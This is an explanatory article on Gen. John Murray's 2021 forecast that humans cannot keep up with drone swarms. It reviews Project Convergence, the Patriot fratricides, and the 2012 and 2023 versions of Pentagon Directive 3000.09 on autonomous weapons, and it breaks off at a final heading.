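# Gen. John Murray's forecast that humans cannot keep up with drone swarms

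## What did Murray say, and about which weapons?

In early 2021 Gen. John "Mike" Murray, the US Army's top officer for modernization, said that people may be too slow to approve each shot against a drone swarm, a group of drones that coordinate with one another. He asked whether machines might make some of those firing decisions, since the drones have nobody aboard. He said a human must still take part in any decision to use lethal force on another human. His remarks added to a long-running argument about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator.

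Murray joined the Army as an infantry officer in 1982, and later led the 3rd Infantry Division and held senior posts in Afghanistan. He was the first commander of Army Futures Command, which opened in Austin, Texas, in 2018 to work out what the Army should buy and how it should fight in the coming decades. Thompson's *Gen. Murray, commanding general of AFC, retires after nearly 40 years* (2021), the Army's farewell article, covers his retirement that December. He made the swarm remarks in his last year in uniform. He gave no date for the forecast, though those around him were planning for 2035.

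### In, on and out of the loop

Officers and engineers usually describe human control of a weapon by the person's place in relation to a "loop", the cycle of finding a target, deciding and firing. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before the weapon fires, as when an artillery crew waits for an officer to accept a computer's suggested target. With a human on the loop, the weapon can engage by itself, but a person watches and can stop it, as when the crew of a Patriot air-defence battery switches it to automatic and stays at the console. With a human out of the loop, the weapon engages with no person approving or supervising at the time.

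The Cipher Brief's *Former top NATO commander warns of drone swarm threat* gives an example of humans being "out of the loop", in which aerial drones pick and attack their own targets after launch. When the interviewer raised this example, retired Gen. Philip Breedlove pointed out that a human still chooses the area, teaches the machine what a target looks like and sets its rules. "Out of the loop" therefore describes only the moment of firing.

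### Project Convergence 2020

Much of what Murray said about speed drew on an exercise his command ran at Yuma Proving Ground, Arizona, in August and September 2020. In the exercise, called Project Convergence, the Army tried to connect its sensors and weapons through software, so that a sensor that spotted a target could quickly pass it to the weapon best placed to hit it. C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020) describes one engagement on September 23 from start to finish.

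Satellites in low orbit photographed the battlefield and sent the images to a ground station in Washington state. An AI program there called Prometheus combined the data and identified targets, which then appeared on the operators' digital map. A second program, FIRESTORM, weighed the terrain, the available weapons, their distance and the number of other threats, and recommended a weapon. It also kept two weapons from firing at the same target, which otherwise took a phone call. The operators approved FIRESTORM's choice, a long-range cannon, which fired at a target 40 kilometres away. The time from identification to the firing order was shorter than the shell's flight.

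Officials told C4ISRNET that the whole process had shrunk from 20 minutes to 20 seconds, depending on the quality of the network. Other accounts give different figures. Murray and Hagner, in *Project Convergence* (2021), give 10 to 20 minutes for a traditional call for fire and under 30 seconds at Yuma, while Army Times' *Army commanders must navigate changing rules of war on future complex battlefields* (2021) reports Murray saying that 10 minutes or more became 10 seconds. Together, these accounts support little more precision than "tens of minutes to tens of seconds." All of the figures come from the Army, and the Congressional Research Service (2021), which briefs Congress, wrote that the Army had "supposedly" completed one such sequence within 20 seconds. Roque (2020), who watched the September 23 demonstration for the defence publisher Janes, reported multiple misfires during it.

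A human stayed in the loop throughout. Brig. Gen. Ross Coffman, who ran part of the exercise, told reporters that the technology to remove the person existed but that the Army would not use it for life-or-death decisions. The machines saved time on the steps around the decision, such as sorting images, matching weapons to targets and passing messages, and a person could still approve the shot within seconds. The Yuma exercise gave Murray good evidence that software can speed up the chain. But this was one shot at one distant ground target, so it gave him very little evidence about what happens when a hundred targets arrive together.

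### The remarks in order

The record of Murray's swarm forecast begins in January 2021. He had talked about speed and human control before then, but not in connection with swarms. In March 2020 a reporter for Breaking Defense (2020) asked him what would happen if an enemy took the human out of the loop to kill faster than Americans could react. Murray answered that the problem was not insurmountable, and called American ethics and concern for human life a strength. Schauer reported in *The most important thing the Army is doing* (2020) that, after the Yuma demonstration, Murray said machines do some things better and faster than people, and that much of the work lay in "keeping humans in the loop".

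Murray spoke at a webinar held by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Osborn's *Autonomous Weapons May Fire Without Humans .. But Only on Defense* dates it to January 26. CSIS's own page, *Project Convergence and Army Modernization* (2021), gives January 25, as does the Army's write-up, Olderog's *AFC highlights Project Convergence, latest initiatives* (2021). The write-up is dated January 26, which may explain Osborn's error.

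According to Osborn, Murray allowed that a human might have to make the first decision in defending against a swarm, then said, "I'm just not sure that any human can keep up". He went on to ask how much human involvement "non-lethal decisions" need. Osborn takes "non-lethal" to describe the target, since destroying an unmanned drone kills nobody, even though the guns and missiles used against it can kill people. In that sense of the term, the whole argument depends on knowing that the incoming objects are unmanned, and in the automated defence Osborn sketches, the computer establishes that too before it fires.

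Murray was blunter in an interview with the same journalist. He described little drones flying in different patterns while "all talking to each other", asked his listener to imagine them with lethal effects, and concluded, "There is no human who will be able to keep up with that." The National Interest's *Drone Swarms Could Be Too Fast to Handle. Is AI the Answer?* is undated. It quotes remarks by Col. Marc Pelini, of the Pentagon's office for countering small drones, that ASDNews' *DOD Official Discusses Unmanned Aircraft Systems, Human Decision-Making, AI* (2021) published on February 3, so the article almost certainly came out after the CSIS webinar, though the interview with Murray could have taken place earlier.

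He was more specific in the interview about what the machine would do. He said decisions that involve a human life are "clearly in the human domain", but asked whether a machine could make the initial decision about which defences to use, and in what order, when no life is at stake. This seems to conflict with the webinar, where he thought a human might have to make the first decision. He may have meant that a person would decide to defend and the software would then assign the weapons, but he doesn't say so in any of the published quotations.

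Murray made his fullest statement on April 22, 2021, at an online conference on the law of armed conflict that Army Futures Command held with the Lieber Institute at West Point. He began with his own experience in Afghanistan, where a commander stood at a map board with his intelligence, operations and artillery officers, and a military lawyer always had a say before a strike. He warned that future commanders would seldom get that discussion. He then asked the audience to picture a hundred drones, some carrying weapons and others sensing, jamming or directing the rest. AUSA's *Race for Speed is A New Army Priority* quotes him asking whether a human could pick out which to engage and "then make 100 individual engagement decisions against a drone swarm." He also asked whether a human in the loop was even necessary when the target was a machine. According to Asia Times, he said that with the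 swarm three kilometres out, there would not be 30 seconds to spend around a map board.

Whether people can keep up with a drone swarm is a separate question from whether their approval matters morally when only a machine gets destroyed. Someone could want people to approve every shot even if they are too slow and some drones get through, or see no point in asking them even if they are fast enough. Murray combined the two questions, and his case is strongest where people are too slow and their approval doesn't matter morally.

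He also hedged more in April than in the interview. Asia Times quotes him as saying that the matter was "open for debate" but that he believed there were "nuanced cases" where humans would not keep up. Inside Defense words the sentence slightly differently but also uses "nuanced". He noted that the Army works under policy set by lawmakers as the people's representatives, and added, "Now is the time to have that debate." But he said that for a lethal effect against another person, "you have to have a human in that decision-making process", which he thought was well within existing policy. Breaking Defense's *Artificial Intelligence, Lawyers And Laws Of War* reports the same statement.

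### What the headlines made of it

Most people encountered these remarks in stories about the Pentagon relaxing its rules on human control. Lifeboat Foundation's *To Defeat Enemy Drone Swarms* (2021) reposts the opening of a news report from the week of the CSIS webinar, under a headline saying that troops "May Have to Take a Back Seat to Machines". The report's first sentence describes Murray as saying that the Pentagon may have to relax those rules. The Defense Post's *US General Suggests Human Control Over AI Not Always Possible* also used the verb "relax", as did Asia Times in April.

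All three use "relax" only in paraphrase, never in a direct quotation. The Defense Post's headline fits badly with the quotation beneath it, in which Murray calls the task "not impossible, but harder" when the drones are small and come in swarms. The headline also omits the drone swarms, which makes the story sound like a general asking for machines that choose whom to kill.

Still, the reporters had a point, because if the rules required a person to approve every shot, a machine that fires on a swarm by itself would need looser rules, however Murray phrased it. Pelini believed the rules did require this, and told reporters that his office lacked the authority to take a human out of the loop. Murray seems to have seen less of a break with existing practice. In April he pointed to weapons already in service that can fire automatically at incoming rockets or missiles, and said that "in many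 ways we do this already".

In no published remark does Murray propose keeping a human on the loop, supervising and ready to stop the weapon, as the answer to swarms. Those examples have encouraged the idea that he wanted this, and the reading is reasonable. He remarked that Patriot batteries can go on automatic engagement and that "it's a human decision to take it off", which is effectively on-the-loop control. But he called the matter "more nuanced" than a choice between a human in, on or off the loop, which is how Asia Times framed it. Breaking Defense's reporter paraphrased him as saying that it may be necessary to take the human *out* of the loop.

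His own article from October 2021 doesn't settle the question. Murray and Hagner, a lieutenant colonel on his staff, mention both human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control, call the discussion important, and write that the Army first has to prove it can build the loop. They also write that there is "always a person making the decision—this is Army policy", with no exception for unmanned targets. The footnote to that sentence cites Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* and no Army regulation. Taken literally, the sentence would rule out what Murray had raised in April. But the passage is about Project Convergence and its targeting software, so he probably wasn't thinking of drone defence when he signed it.

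### Three claims inside the forecast

Murray told the West Point audience that anyone who talks about the future should first admit that they are probably wrong, and should aim to be "more right than wrong". His forecast contains three claims, and some could prove right even if others prove wrong.

1. **Humans will be too slow in some engagements.** This is a claim about people, machines and time. Its strength varies from "no human" in the interview to "nuanced cases" in April, and the April wording is much easier to satisfy.

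2. **Approval of each shot will give way against unmanned targets.** Murray mostly put this as a question, and the press turned it into a prediction. It concerns rules and practice, so it could come true even if the first claim proved exaggerated, or fail because lawmakers preferred to accept the losses.

3. **A human will stay in decisions to kill people.** He stated this mainly as a principle. It is also a forecast, since he told the same audience that AI would go on serving human decision-makers for the near term and "probably far into the future" where the decision means taking a life.

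## Are humans too slow to approve each shot, and what did critics answer?

In April 2021, Murray described a swarm of a hundred drones three kilometres away. He gave no speed, so checking his claim requires assuming one. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), a plausible speed for a small drone with rotors, the swarm arrives in 100 seconds, and one person approving a hundred shots has one second for each. At 100 metres per second (360 km/h), which would require a fast winged drone, it arrives in 30 seconds, leaving 0.3 seconds per shot. Most people need about a quarter of a second just to press a button when a light comes on.

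Even these figures overstate the time available, because they assume the operator can approve the last shot as the last drone arrives. If the defenders must destroy every drone at least a kilometre away, the time per shot falls to 0.67 seconds at the lower speed and 0.2 seconds at the higher one.

But the result depends heavily on details Murray did not specify. The table shows the time available for each decision if all hundred drones fly straight in together.

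| Arrangement | At 30 m/s | At 100 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| One operator, detection at 3 km | 1 s | 0.3 s |
| Four operators sharing the targets, 3 km | 4 s | 1.2 s |
| One operator, detection at 10 km | 3.3 s | 1 s |
| Four operators, detection at 10 km | 13.3 s | 4 s |
| One operator approving groups of ten, 3 km | 10 s | 3 s |
| One approval for the whole swarm, 3 km | 100 s | 30 s |

Extra operators help only if software divides the targets among them, so that two people don't work on the same drone. Earlier detection is hard to rely on. In Murray's scenario, as Breaking Defense reported it, the drones fly low and jam American sensors to stay hidden until the last moment. Bell (2022) adds in *Countering Swarms* that the size and speed of small drones limit radar, cameras and acoustic sensors.

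Approving targets in groups makes the most difference. With 30 to 100 seconds for a single decision, a person can look at the display, check for friendly aircraft and say yes or no. Some weapons suit group approval. Osborn mentions area weapons and jamming as answers to a swarm, and Bell, an Army colonel, mentions high-powered microwaves, which the Air Force was testing. If one burst disabled twenty drones, five decisions would cover a hundred drones.

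The weapon may also be slower than the person. Suppose a gun takes five seconds to turn, fire and destroy a drone. It can destroy only 20 drones in 100 seconds, and the operator has five seconds to approve each target while the gun deals with the previous one. Removing the operator would not destroy drones any faster, because the defenders have too few guns. Murray's argument therefore holds only if the defenders have enough firepower to beat the swarm when nobody has to approve the shots.

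The arithmetic shows that one person can't give separate, considered approval to fire on each of a hundred drones that arrive together at short range. A person in the loop could still approve targets in groups, and a person on the loop could still supervise, though not veto individual shots at this pace. In practice, the supervisor can only stop all the firing, or the firing in one sector, and must notice in time that something is wrong.

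### C-RAM, Phalanx and Patriot

Murray pointed to weapons that already work this way. The Counter-Rocket, Artillery and Mortar system (C-RAM), which protected American bases in Iraq and Afghanistan, derives from Phalanx, the Navy's anti-missile gun. As Murray described it in Asia Times, C-RAM fires on a radar hit, shuts down if it detects a conflict in the radar picture, and resumes when the conflict clears. Asia Times credits it with more than 375 intercepts and no harm to friendly forces or bystanders. That is a good record, but its targets were easy to identify. A mortar shell never has a pilot, and few other things in the sky move like a shell. Drones are harder to identify because an attacker's drone can look much like the defenders' own.

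The Patriot missile system is a less reassuring precedent. Its operator is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces the automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s anti-missile system the Army built for nuclear war. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot on and off since the late 1970s. He thought Safeguard's logic suited the edge of space, where almost anything incoming was hostile, but not the crowded airspace where Patriot operated. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. In the 1991 Gulf War, they used it against Iraqi Scud missiles, which left too little time for manual control, and its apparent success led the Army to trust it.

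On the night of March 22, 2003, a Patriot crew's display in Kuwait showed a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to base as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, heading straight for the battery. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew sent an electronic friend-or-foe challenge and got no reply, most likely because a power failure had disabled the jet's transponder. With about a minute to decide, they followed their rules and launched, killing the pilot and navigator.

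The British inquiry board found that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were much too broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. The battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew had a poor view of the wider airspace. Their training had taught them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

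Commanders then tried to give themselves a chance to check targets before firing. According to Hawley, they left batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. On April 2, radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the battalion's fire ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare, but a battery in automatic mode fired. The interceptor searched for the nonexistent ballistic missile and hit a Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lt. Nathan White.

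In the official account, given in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), the command centre instead deliberately ordered the launch of two missiles. Two batteries had reported the same supposed missile, and each report had made the operators more confident in the others. In both accounts, people were supervising the system and didn't catch the mistake. Breaking Defense and Asia Times attribute all three deaths to Patriots in automated mode, but this doesn't fit the Tornado case well, because the British board found that the crew launched the missile.

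The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that Patriot's largely automatic protocol suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq, where crews faced nine enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. It recommended more operator control. Hawley, one of Patriot's best-informed critics, agreed that crews had trusted the machine too much, but still thought near-autonomous operation was clearly necessary in a saturation attack, when more weapons arrive at once than the defence can handle one by one. His view supports Murray on the hundred-drone case.

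Hawley calls the crews' mistake automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) places most of the blame on the Army. It had put inexperienced people in key posts and drilled them in routines, and the operators never learned enough about the classification errors found in tests. The general who requested Hawley's study described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

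The Tornado crew had a minute for one target, while Murray's operator would have one second at 30 metres per second. An operator who pressed "approve" every second would satisfy a rule requiring a human in the loop while adding almost no judgment. This supports Murray's case against individual approval, and it also weakens the assumption that a supervisor on the loop will step in at the right moment.

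### The comparison of 98.8 percent with 80 percent

Murray also argued that machines could identify targets more accurately than soldiers. He recalled that the Army tested tank gunners with flash cards showing vehicles such as the Soviet T-72, the American Abrams and the Israeli Merkava. A 19-year-old who got 80 percent right could then operate a 120-millimetre cannon. He said algorithms on the Army's experimental platforms "can get to about 98.8% accuracy."

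The 80 percent is the lowest score the Army would accept from gunners, not their usual score. The 98.8 percent seems to be a best result. Murray didn't say which images the algorithm saw, how many kinds of vehicle it had to tell apart, or whether any soldiers took the same test. Without that information, nobody can tell how much of the 18.8-point gap comes from the algorithm.

Flash cards also leave out much of what makes identification hard in combat. A card always shows a vehicle, and the soldier only has to name it. A gunner may be looking at a decoy, a farmer's truck or a shape half hidden by smoke. Calling a friendly tank hostile is also far worse than confusing two enemy models, but a single accuracy figure counts both errors equally.

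Murray's accuracy figure also does not account for how often real enemies appear. The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles in Iraq at about 4,000 to 1. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of friendly flights as missiles, it would produce 48 false alarms for every real missile. Patriot had a far lower error rate than that and still killed three people. Murray's figure was for ground vehicles, not aircraft, so this example only illustrates why a high score can be inadequate.

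Murray used the comparison to argue for algorithms that advise gunners, and he said the soldier still decides whether to fire. The comparison therefore gives little support to letting a machine fire at drones by itself. A very accurate algorithm may also worsen automation bias, since a soldier who sees it succeed for weeks has less reason to check its advice.

### The DARPA exercise near Seattle

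DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already tested what happens when one person has too many machines to watch. Its *Teams Demonstrate Swarm Tactics in Fourth Major OFFSET Field Experiment* (2020) describes an exercise in a mock town at Joint Base Lewis-McChord in Washington state. Two teams, from Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, used ground robots and drones to find and secure simulated items.

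Will Knight reported on the August 2020 exercise in a Wired article of May 10, 2021, which Mind Matters' *Marks* quotes. In Knight's account, several dozen drones and tanklike robots searched for simulated terrorists, and no operator could watch all of them closely, so the machines' instructions allowed them to find and "eliminate" enemy combatants when necessary. The robots carried radio transmitters instead of weapons. Timothy Chung, who managed the programme, told Wired that people sometimes react too slowly to attacks on several fronts, and that the machines can do better when nobody intervenes.

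The exercise supports Murray's point about attention, but its robots searched a town with simulated people among the targets, whereas he was talking about defence against unmanned drones. It also barely tested identification. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) explains that the programme used printed tags, which the robots' cameras could easily read, to stand for hostile people, non-combatants and other objects. A robot identified what it had found by looking up the tag's number.

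Adams and colleagues, who worked on the Raytheon team, studied its two swarm commanders at the programme's final exercise in November 2021. Each commander wore a virtual-reality headset and gave orders such as to survey a building, and software could choose which robots carried them out. An algorithm classed the commander as overloaded in only 3.2 percent of 12,181 workload estimates. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams compares the commander to a quarterback choosing a play and says one person can't drive so many vehicles individually.

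The sample was only two trained commanders, and directing one's own robots is easier than deciding within 30 seconds whether to shoot at someone else's. Still, the result fits the decision-time calculation well. One person could direct about a hundred machines by giving orders to groups.

### The reactions of 2021

Robert J. Marks, a swarm-intelligence researcher at Baylor University who wrote *The Case for Killer Robots*, agreed with Murray. He argued that when two swarms fight, each drone may need to react within milliseconds, and compared this to a gunfight in which the slower draw usually dies. He said he was impressed by Murray, who had visited his lab. Marks thought the danger was that a weapon might fail to do what its designers intended, or do more than they intended, so he called for careful design, extensive testing and expert users. His argument about speed is strong for fights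 between swarms, but he went further than Murray by arguing for autonomous weapons in general.

Pelini, of the counter-drone office, said in ASDNews, without taking a side, that policy required a human "within the decision cycle at some point to authorize the engagement". The phrase "at some point" could allow one approval for a group of drones. He also expected operators facing hundreds or thousands of drones to want software that would offer firing solutions quickly or operate within set parameters.

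Paul Scharre, who wrote *Army of None*, came closest to answering Murray's question. He told Wired that the debate needed to go beyond whether a human is in the loop, and asked whether someone who decides to engage a swarm needs to select each drone individually. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which opposes autonomous weapons, wanted them stigmatized and banned. He warned in the same article that they could become cheap enough for terrorists. He was mainly answering a congressional advisory commission that had opposed a ban, and his argument doesn't address a gun that shoots down drones over a base.

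The European Parliament's guidelines date from the week before Murray's January webinar, according to The Defense Post, so they weren't a response to him either. They called for a ban on autonomous weapons "without meaningful human control". In the wording Asia Times quotes, a human must always make the decision to select a target and take lethal action. That wording doesn't settle the question Murray raised, whether destroying an unmanned drone counts as "lethal action". Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also objected to autonomous weapons in general, calling human control over the use of force "a moral imperative" in The Cipher Brief's *Swarming the Battlefield*.

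### Testing the objections

Patriot's record most supports the worry about misidentified targets. Supporters of automatic fire can reply that engineers should narrow what the machine may shoot at, as the Tornado board recommended, and that hurried human approval wouldn't catch many errors anyway. Both points are fair, though an enemy could design weapons that fall outside narrow criteria. Bell notes that defenders must tell hostile drones from friendly ones. Mistakes there would destroy equipment and perhaps ruin a mission, but wouldn't kill a pilot.

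The risk to crewed aircraft nearby is more serious, though human operators also shoot them down by mistake. Janes reports that the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18F over the Red Sea on December 22, 2024, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes a near miss with a second jet. The best answer is to keep crewed aircraft away from automatic fire. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft, and commanders could limit automatic fire to small objects flying low near a base. This would protect a jet at 18,000 feet, roughly the Tornado's height, better than it would protect a helicopter bringing in casualties during the attack.

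Critics could also fear that permission to fire in defence will spread to attack. Murray's answer was the limit he had set on lethal force against people. But limiting fire to defence is different from limiting it to unmanned targets, since a defender may fire at a drone's control truck with a crew inside, and an attacker may fire at unmanned vehicles. Such limits can also weaken, as they did with Patriot, when the Army went from advising against automatic mode to relying on it without much reconsideration. A written rule would help more if engineers also built the limit into the weapon's software.

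Bell warns that fully autonomous weapons raise the risk of miscalculation, and that an unexpected decision by the AI could provoke a counterattack. He is mainly concerned with states that launch autonomous swarms. A gun that destroys drones over its own base is less provocative, but it could still shoot down a surveillance drone in a tense moment when a commander would have held fire. Keeping automatic mode off until an attack begins would reduce that risk, but someone would have to recognize the attack and switch the mode on within the same 30 to 100 seconds.

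## Did Pentagon policy require a human in the loop, and what did the 2023 update change?

When Murray spoke in 2021, Pentagon policy did not require a person to approve each shot. It let a weapon fire on its own at a swarm attacking a crewed base, as long as someone supervised the weapon and could stop it. The 2023 update kept and widened that permission.

Directive 3000.09 sets Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons. Deputy Defense Secretary Ashton Carter signed its earlier version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), in November 2012, and it was still in force in 2021 with minor administrative edits. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced it on January 25, 2023. Neither version bans autonomous weapons or uses the phrase "human in the loop".

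Officials and reporters often assumed otherwise. Gregory Allen, who ran an AI governance project at the think tank CSIS, gave several examples in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* (2022). He called Pelini "simply wrong" to say that policy required a human to authorize the engagement. He also faulted Breaking Defense for describing a human role in lethal decisions as official policy, and Murray for saying that such a role was "well within our current policies". Murray's wording is easier to defend, because he may have meant only that the policy allowed a human role.

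### Who selects the target

The directive classifies weapons mainly by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system selects its own targets, while a semi-autonomous one engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon's software may still find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones and time the shot.

Some autonomous weapons let a person stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The 2012 policy calls these "human-supervised", and the 2023 update calls them "operator-supervised". Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches this category to a human on the loop, and the semi-autonomous category roughly to a human in the loop.

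The semi-autonomous category fits only loosely, because an operator may select a whole group at once. The 2023 text gives "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" as an example of a specific target group, and rules out general classes such as a model of aircraft. An approaching swarm looks much like such a flight. If it counts as one, an operator could approve fire on all hundred drones with one decision, and the weapon would still be semi-autonomous. This reading is harder to apply when the swarm splits up or a second wave joins it. Just Security raises a similar problem with a tank formation that scatters before the drones sent to attack it arrive.

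Both versions also require designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but neither defines "appropriate". According to Just Security, the American mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level depends on where the weapon operates. A commander might exercise this judgment by deciding when and in which sector to turn on automatic fire, without approving individual shots.

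The directive's other requirements are firmer. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time that fits the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request more input. Its users must follow the law of war and the rules of engagement, which set out when troops may fire. Those rules can be stricter than the directive, so a commander could still insist on approving every shot from a weapon the Pentagon had cleared to fire by itself.

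### How the senior review works

Under the 2012 rules, an office that wanted to build a weapon with autonomous functions had to go through these steps:

1. Check whether the directive applied. It left out cyber weapons, unarmed drones, mines and unguided munitions, among other things.

2. Check whether the weapon was exempt from senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons were exempt. So were some supervised defensive weapons, and autonomous systems that used non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as some jammers do. Exempt weapons still went through ordinary procurement, testing and legal review.

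3. For any other autonomous weapon, get approval before formal development from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They had to confirm five points, including that the design allowed appropriate human judgment, that the office had planned realistic tests and that lawyers had completed a preliminary review.

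4. Get approval from the same three officials again before fielding. This time they had to confirm six points, which covered test results, training, the operator's controls and a full legal review.

In cases of urgent military need, the three officials could ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive these requirements, except the legal review.

Allen thought the process was extremely demanding, and cited as proof that no Pentagon organization had even tried to complete it. That is weak proof, because the exemptions covered the autonomous weapons the military already used most, such as missile defences.

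### Murray's swarm and the 2012 exemption

The exemption for defensive weapons closely fits Murray's example. It allowed human-supervised autonomous weapons to select and engage targets "for local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". It covered the "static defense of manned installations" and the "onboard defense of manned platforms", such as crewed ships and vehicles, but not "selecting humans as targets".

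The directive defines neither "time-critical" nor "saturation", but Murray's hundred drones would meet any ordinary meaning of both. The Army could therefore have built a gun that selected and fired on the drones by itself while a soldier supervised, without senior review. Software could also have assigned the defences, as Murray suggested. Jamming faced even fewer restrictions, because the exemption for non-lethal force didn't require a supervisor. High-powered microwaves might have qualified for the same exemption, because the directive counts directed energy as a form of electronic attack.

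So for the defence of a crewed base, the Pentagon did not need to relax this policy to allow what Murray described. Allen found it "remarkable" that a colonel who worked on counter-drone weapons thought the policy forbade something it expressly exempted.

The exemption had gaps, though. It did not cover:

- a weapon with nobody supervising it;
- the defence of uncrewed vehicles;
- a weapon on one vehicle that defended another, since the text allowed only "onboard" defence of vehicles;
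- a weapon that went looking for drones far from anything it was defending.

Soldiers on foot in open country also seem to fall outside it, since they are neither an installation nor a platform. In all these cases the Army could still have sought senior approval. Pelini's remark that his office lacked authority is more accurate if he meant a weapon without a supervisor.

Supervision is also harder to guarantee against a swarm than the exemption implies. The definition requires a design that lets the operator stop the weapon before it does unacceptable damage, but nobody can veto individual shots fired at one per second. Whether a fast gun qualifies as supervised depends on how much harm a few seconds of mistaken fire could do. Those seconds might do very little harm over an empty training range but could kill a helicopter crew near a landing pad.

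Murray's limit was also stricter than the directive he worked under. His limit covered all lethal force against people, whereas the exemption excluded only weapons that select humans as targets. A supervised weapon could still fire automatically at an aircraft with a pilot inside. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, lists aircraft and vehicles among the permitted targets. A weapon designed to target people directly needed senior review, but if the officials approved it, the directive did not require a person to authorize each attack.

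### The two texts compared

| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" | Unchanged |
| Limits on engagements | Time | Time, area and other relevant limits |
| "Specific target group" | Undefined | A discrete group, such as one flight of aircraft |
| Exempt defence of crewed bases and vehicles | Local defence, onboard for vehicles | Adds networked defence |
| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | Needs senior review | Exempt if supervised and aimed at equipment |
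| Approval before development | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition, technology and logistics; chairman of the Joint Chiefs | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering; vice chairman |
| Approval before fielding | Same three officials | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment; vice chairman |
| Who may request a waiver | The three officials together | Any one of four officials |
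| Modified weapons | No rule on repeat review | New review if the changes are substantial |
| Artificial intelligence | Not mentioned | Ethics principles and specific tests |

Some of these changes reflect the Pentagon's 2018 split of the acquisition under secretary's job into two. Others are changes of wording. The 2023 text replaces "human operator" with "operator" throughout, and *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* argues that this alters the definition of an autonomous weapon. Scharre thinks the core of the definition is the same, and his case is stronger because both versions define an operator as a person.

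The wider exemptions matter more. "Networked defense" allows a supervised weapon to protect a base or crewed vehicle without being located there. Scharre explains that the old rule kept people near the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Nothing in the new directive permits a weapon to keep firing after its network fails with no supervisor on site, although Breaking Defense concluded that it may. Under the directive's definitions, operators must be able to stop a supervised weapon even when it fails, and the listed causes of failure include "communications degradation", so a weapon that kept firing after losing its only link to a supervisor would have trouble meeting that standard.

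Supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles must still be for local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks, but Scharre noticed that this condition doesn't apply to those defending uncrewed vehicles. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work". He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an automatic cannon for self-defence. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them as long as it didn't target people, although tanks usually have people inside. The other conditions still apply, including supervision and the law of war, but Kallenborn's example shows how a defensive exemption could cover much more than shooting down drones.

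The waiver also became easier to request because the three officials no longer have to ask together, though the deputy secretary still has to grant it. The new waiver clause drops the explicit exception for legal reviews. This probably changes little, because a separate section requires the military services to carry out those reviews, and the waiver clause does not mention that section.

### Learning systems and the working group

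The 2023 update added the five ethical principles for AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2020, under which its AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Governability bears most directly on automatic fire, because it requires engineers to build in a way to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways.

Developers of weapons that use AI must also show in tests that they can quickly reprogram the software using new data. The services must monitor weapons after fielding, in case a change in the design or surroundings calls for more testing. These rules apply even to weapons exempt from senior review, so they would cover a gun that defends a base against drones.

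Allen asked in 2022 whether engineers would have to repeat the senior review every time they retrained a machine-learning model. The 2023 text requires a new review only when the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers the weapon. This is a sensible compromise, since attackers change their drones often and a defence that waited months for approval would fall behind. But officials must still judge when retraining has changed a weapon enough to require another review.

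The 2023 update softened the testing standard in one respect. The 2012 text required measures to "ensure" that weapons work as expected, while the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. Under the new text, minimizing failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still achieving the mission.

A new Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group advises offices on whether a weapon needs senior review and helps prepare the case, but the senior officials still decide, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems*. Scharre told Breaking Defense that under the old directive it wasn't clear whom to approach. The Pentagon must also make programme offices record why they consider a weapon exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. This requirement may be the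 most useful addition for swarm defence, because weapons that defend against swarms usually skip the senior review.

### "Not a major policy change"

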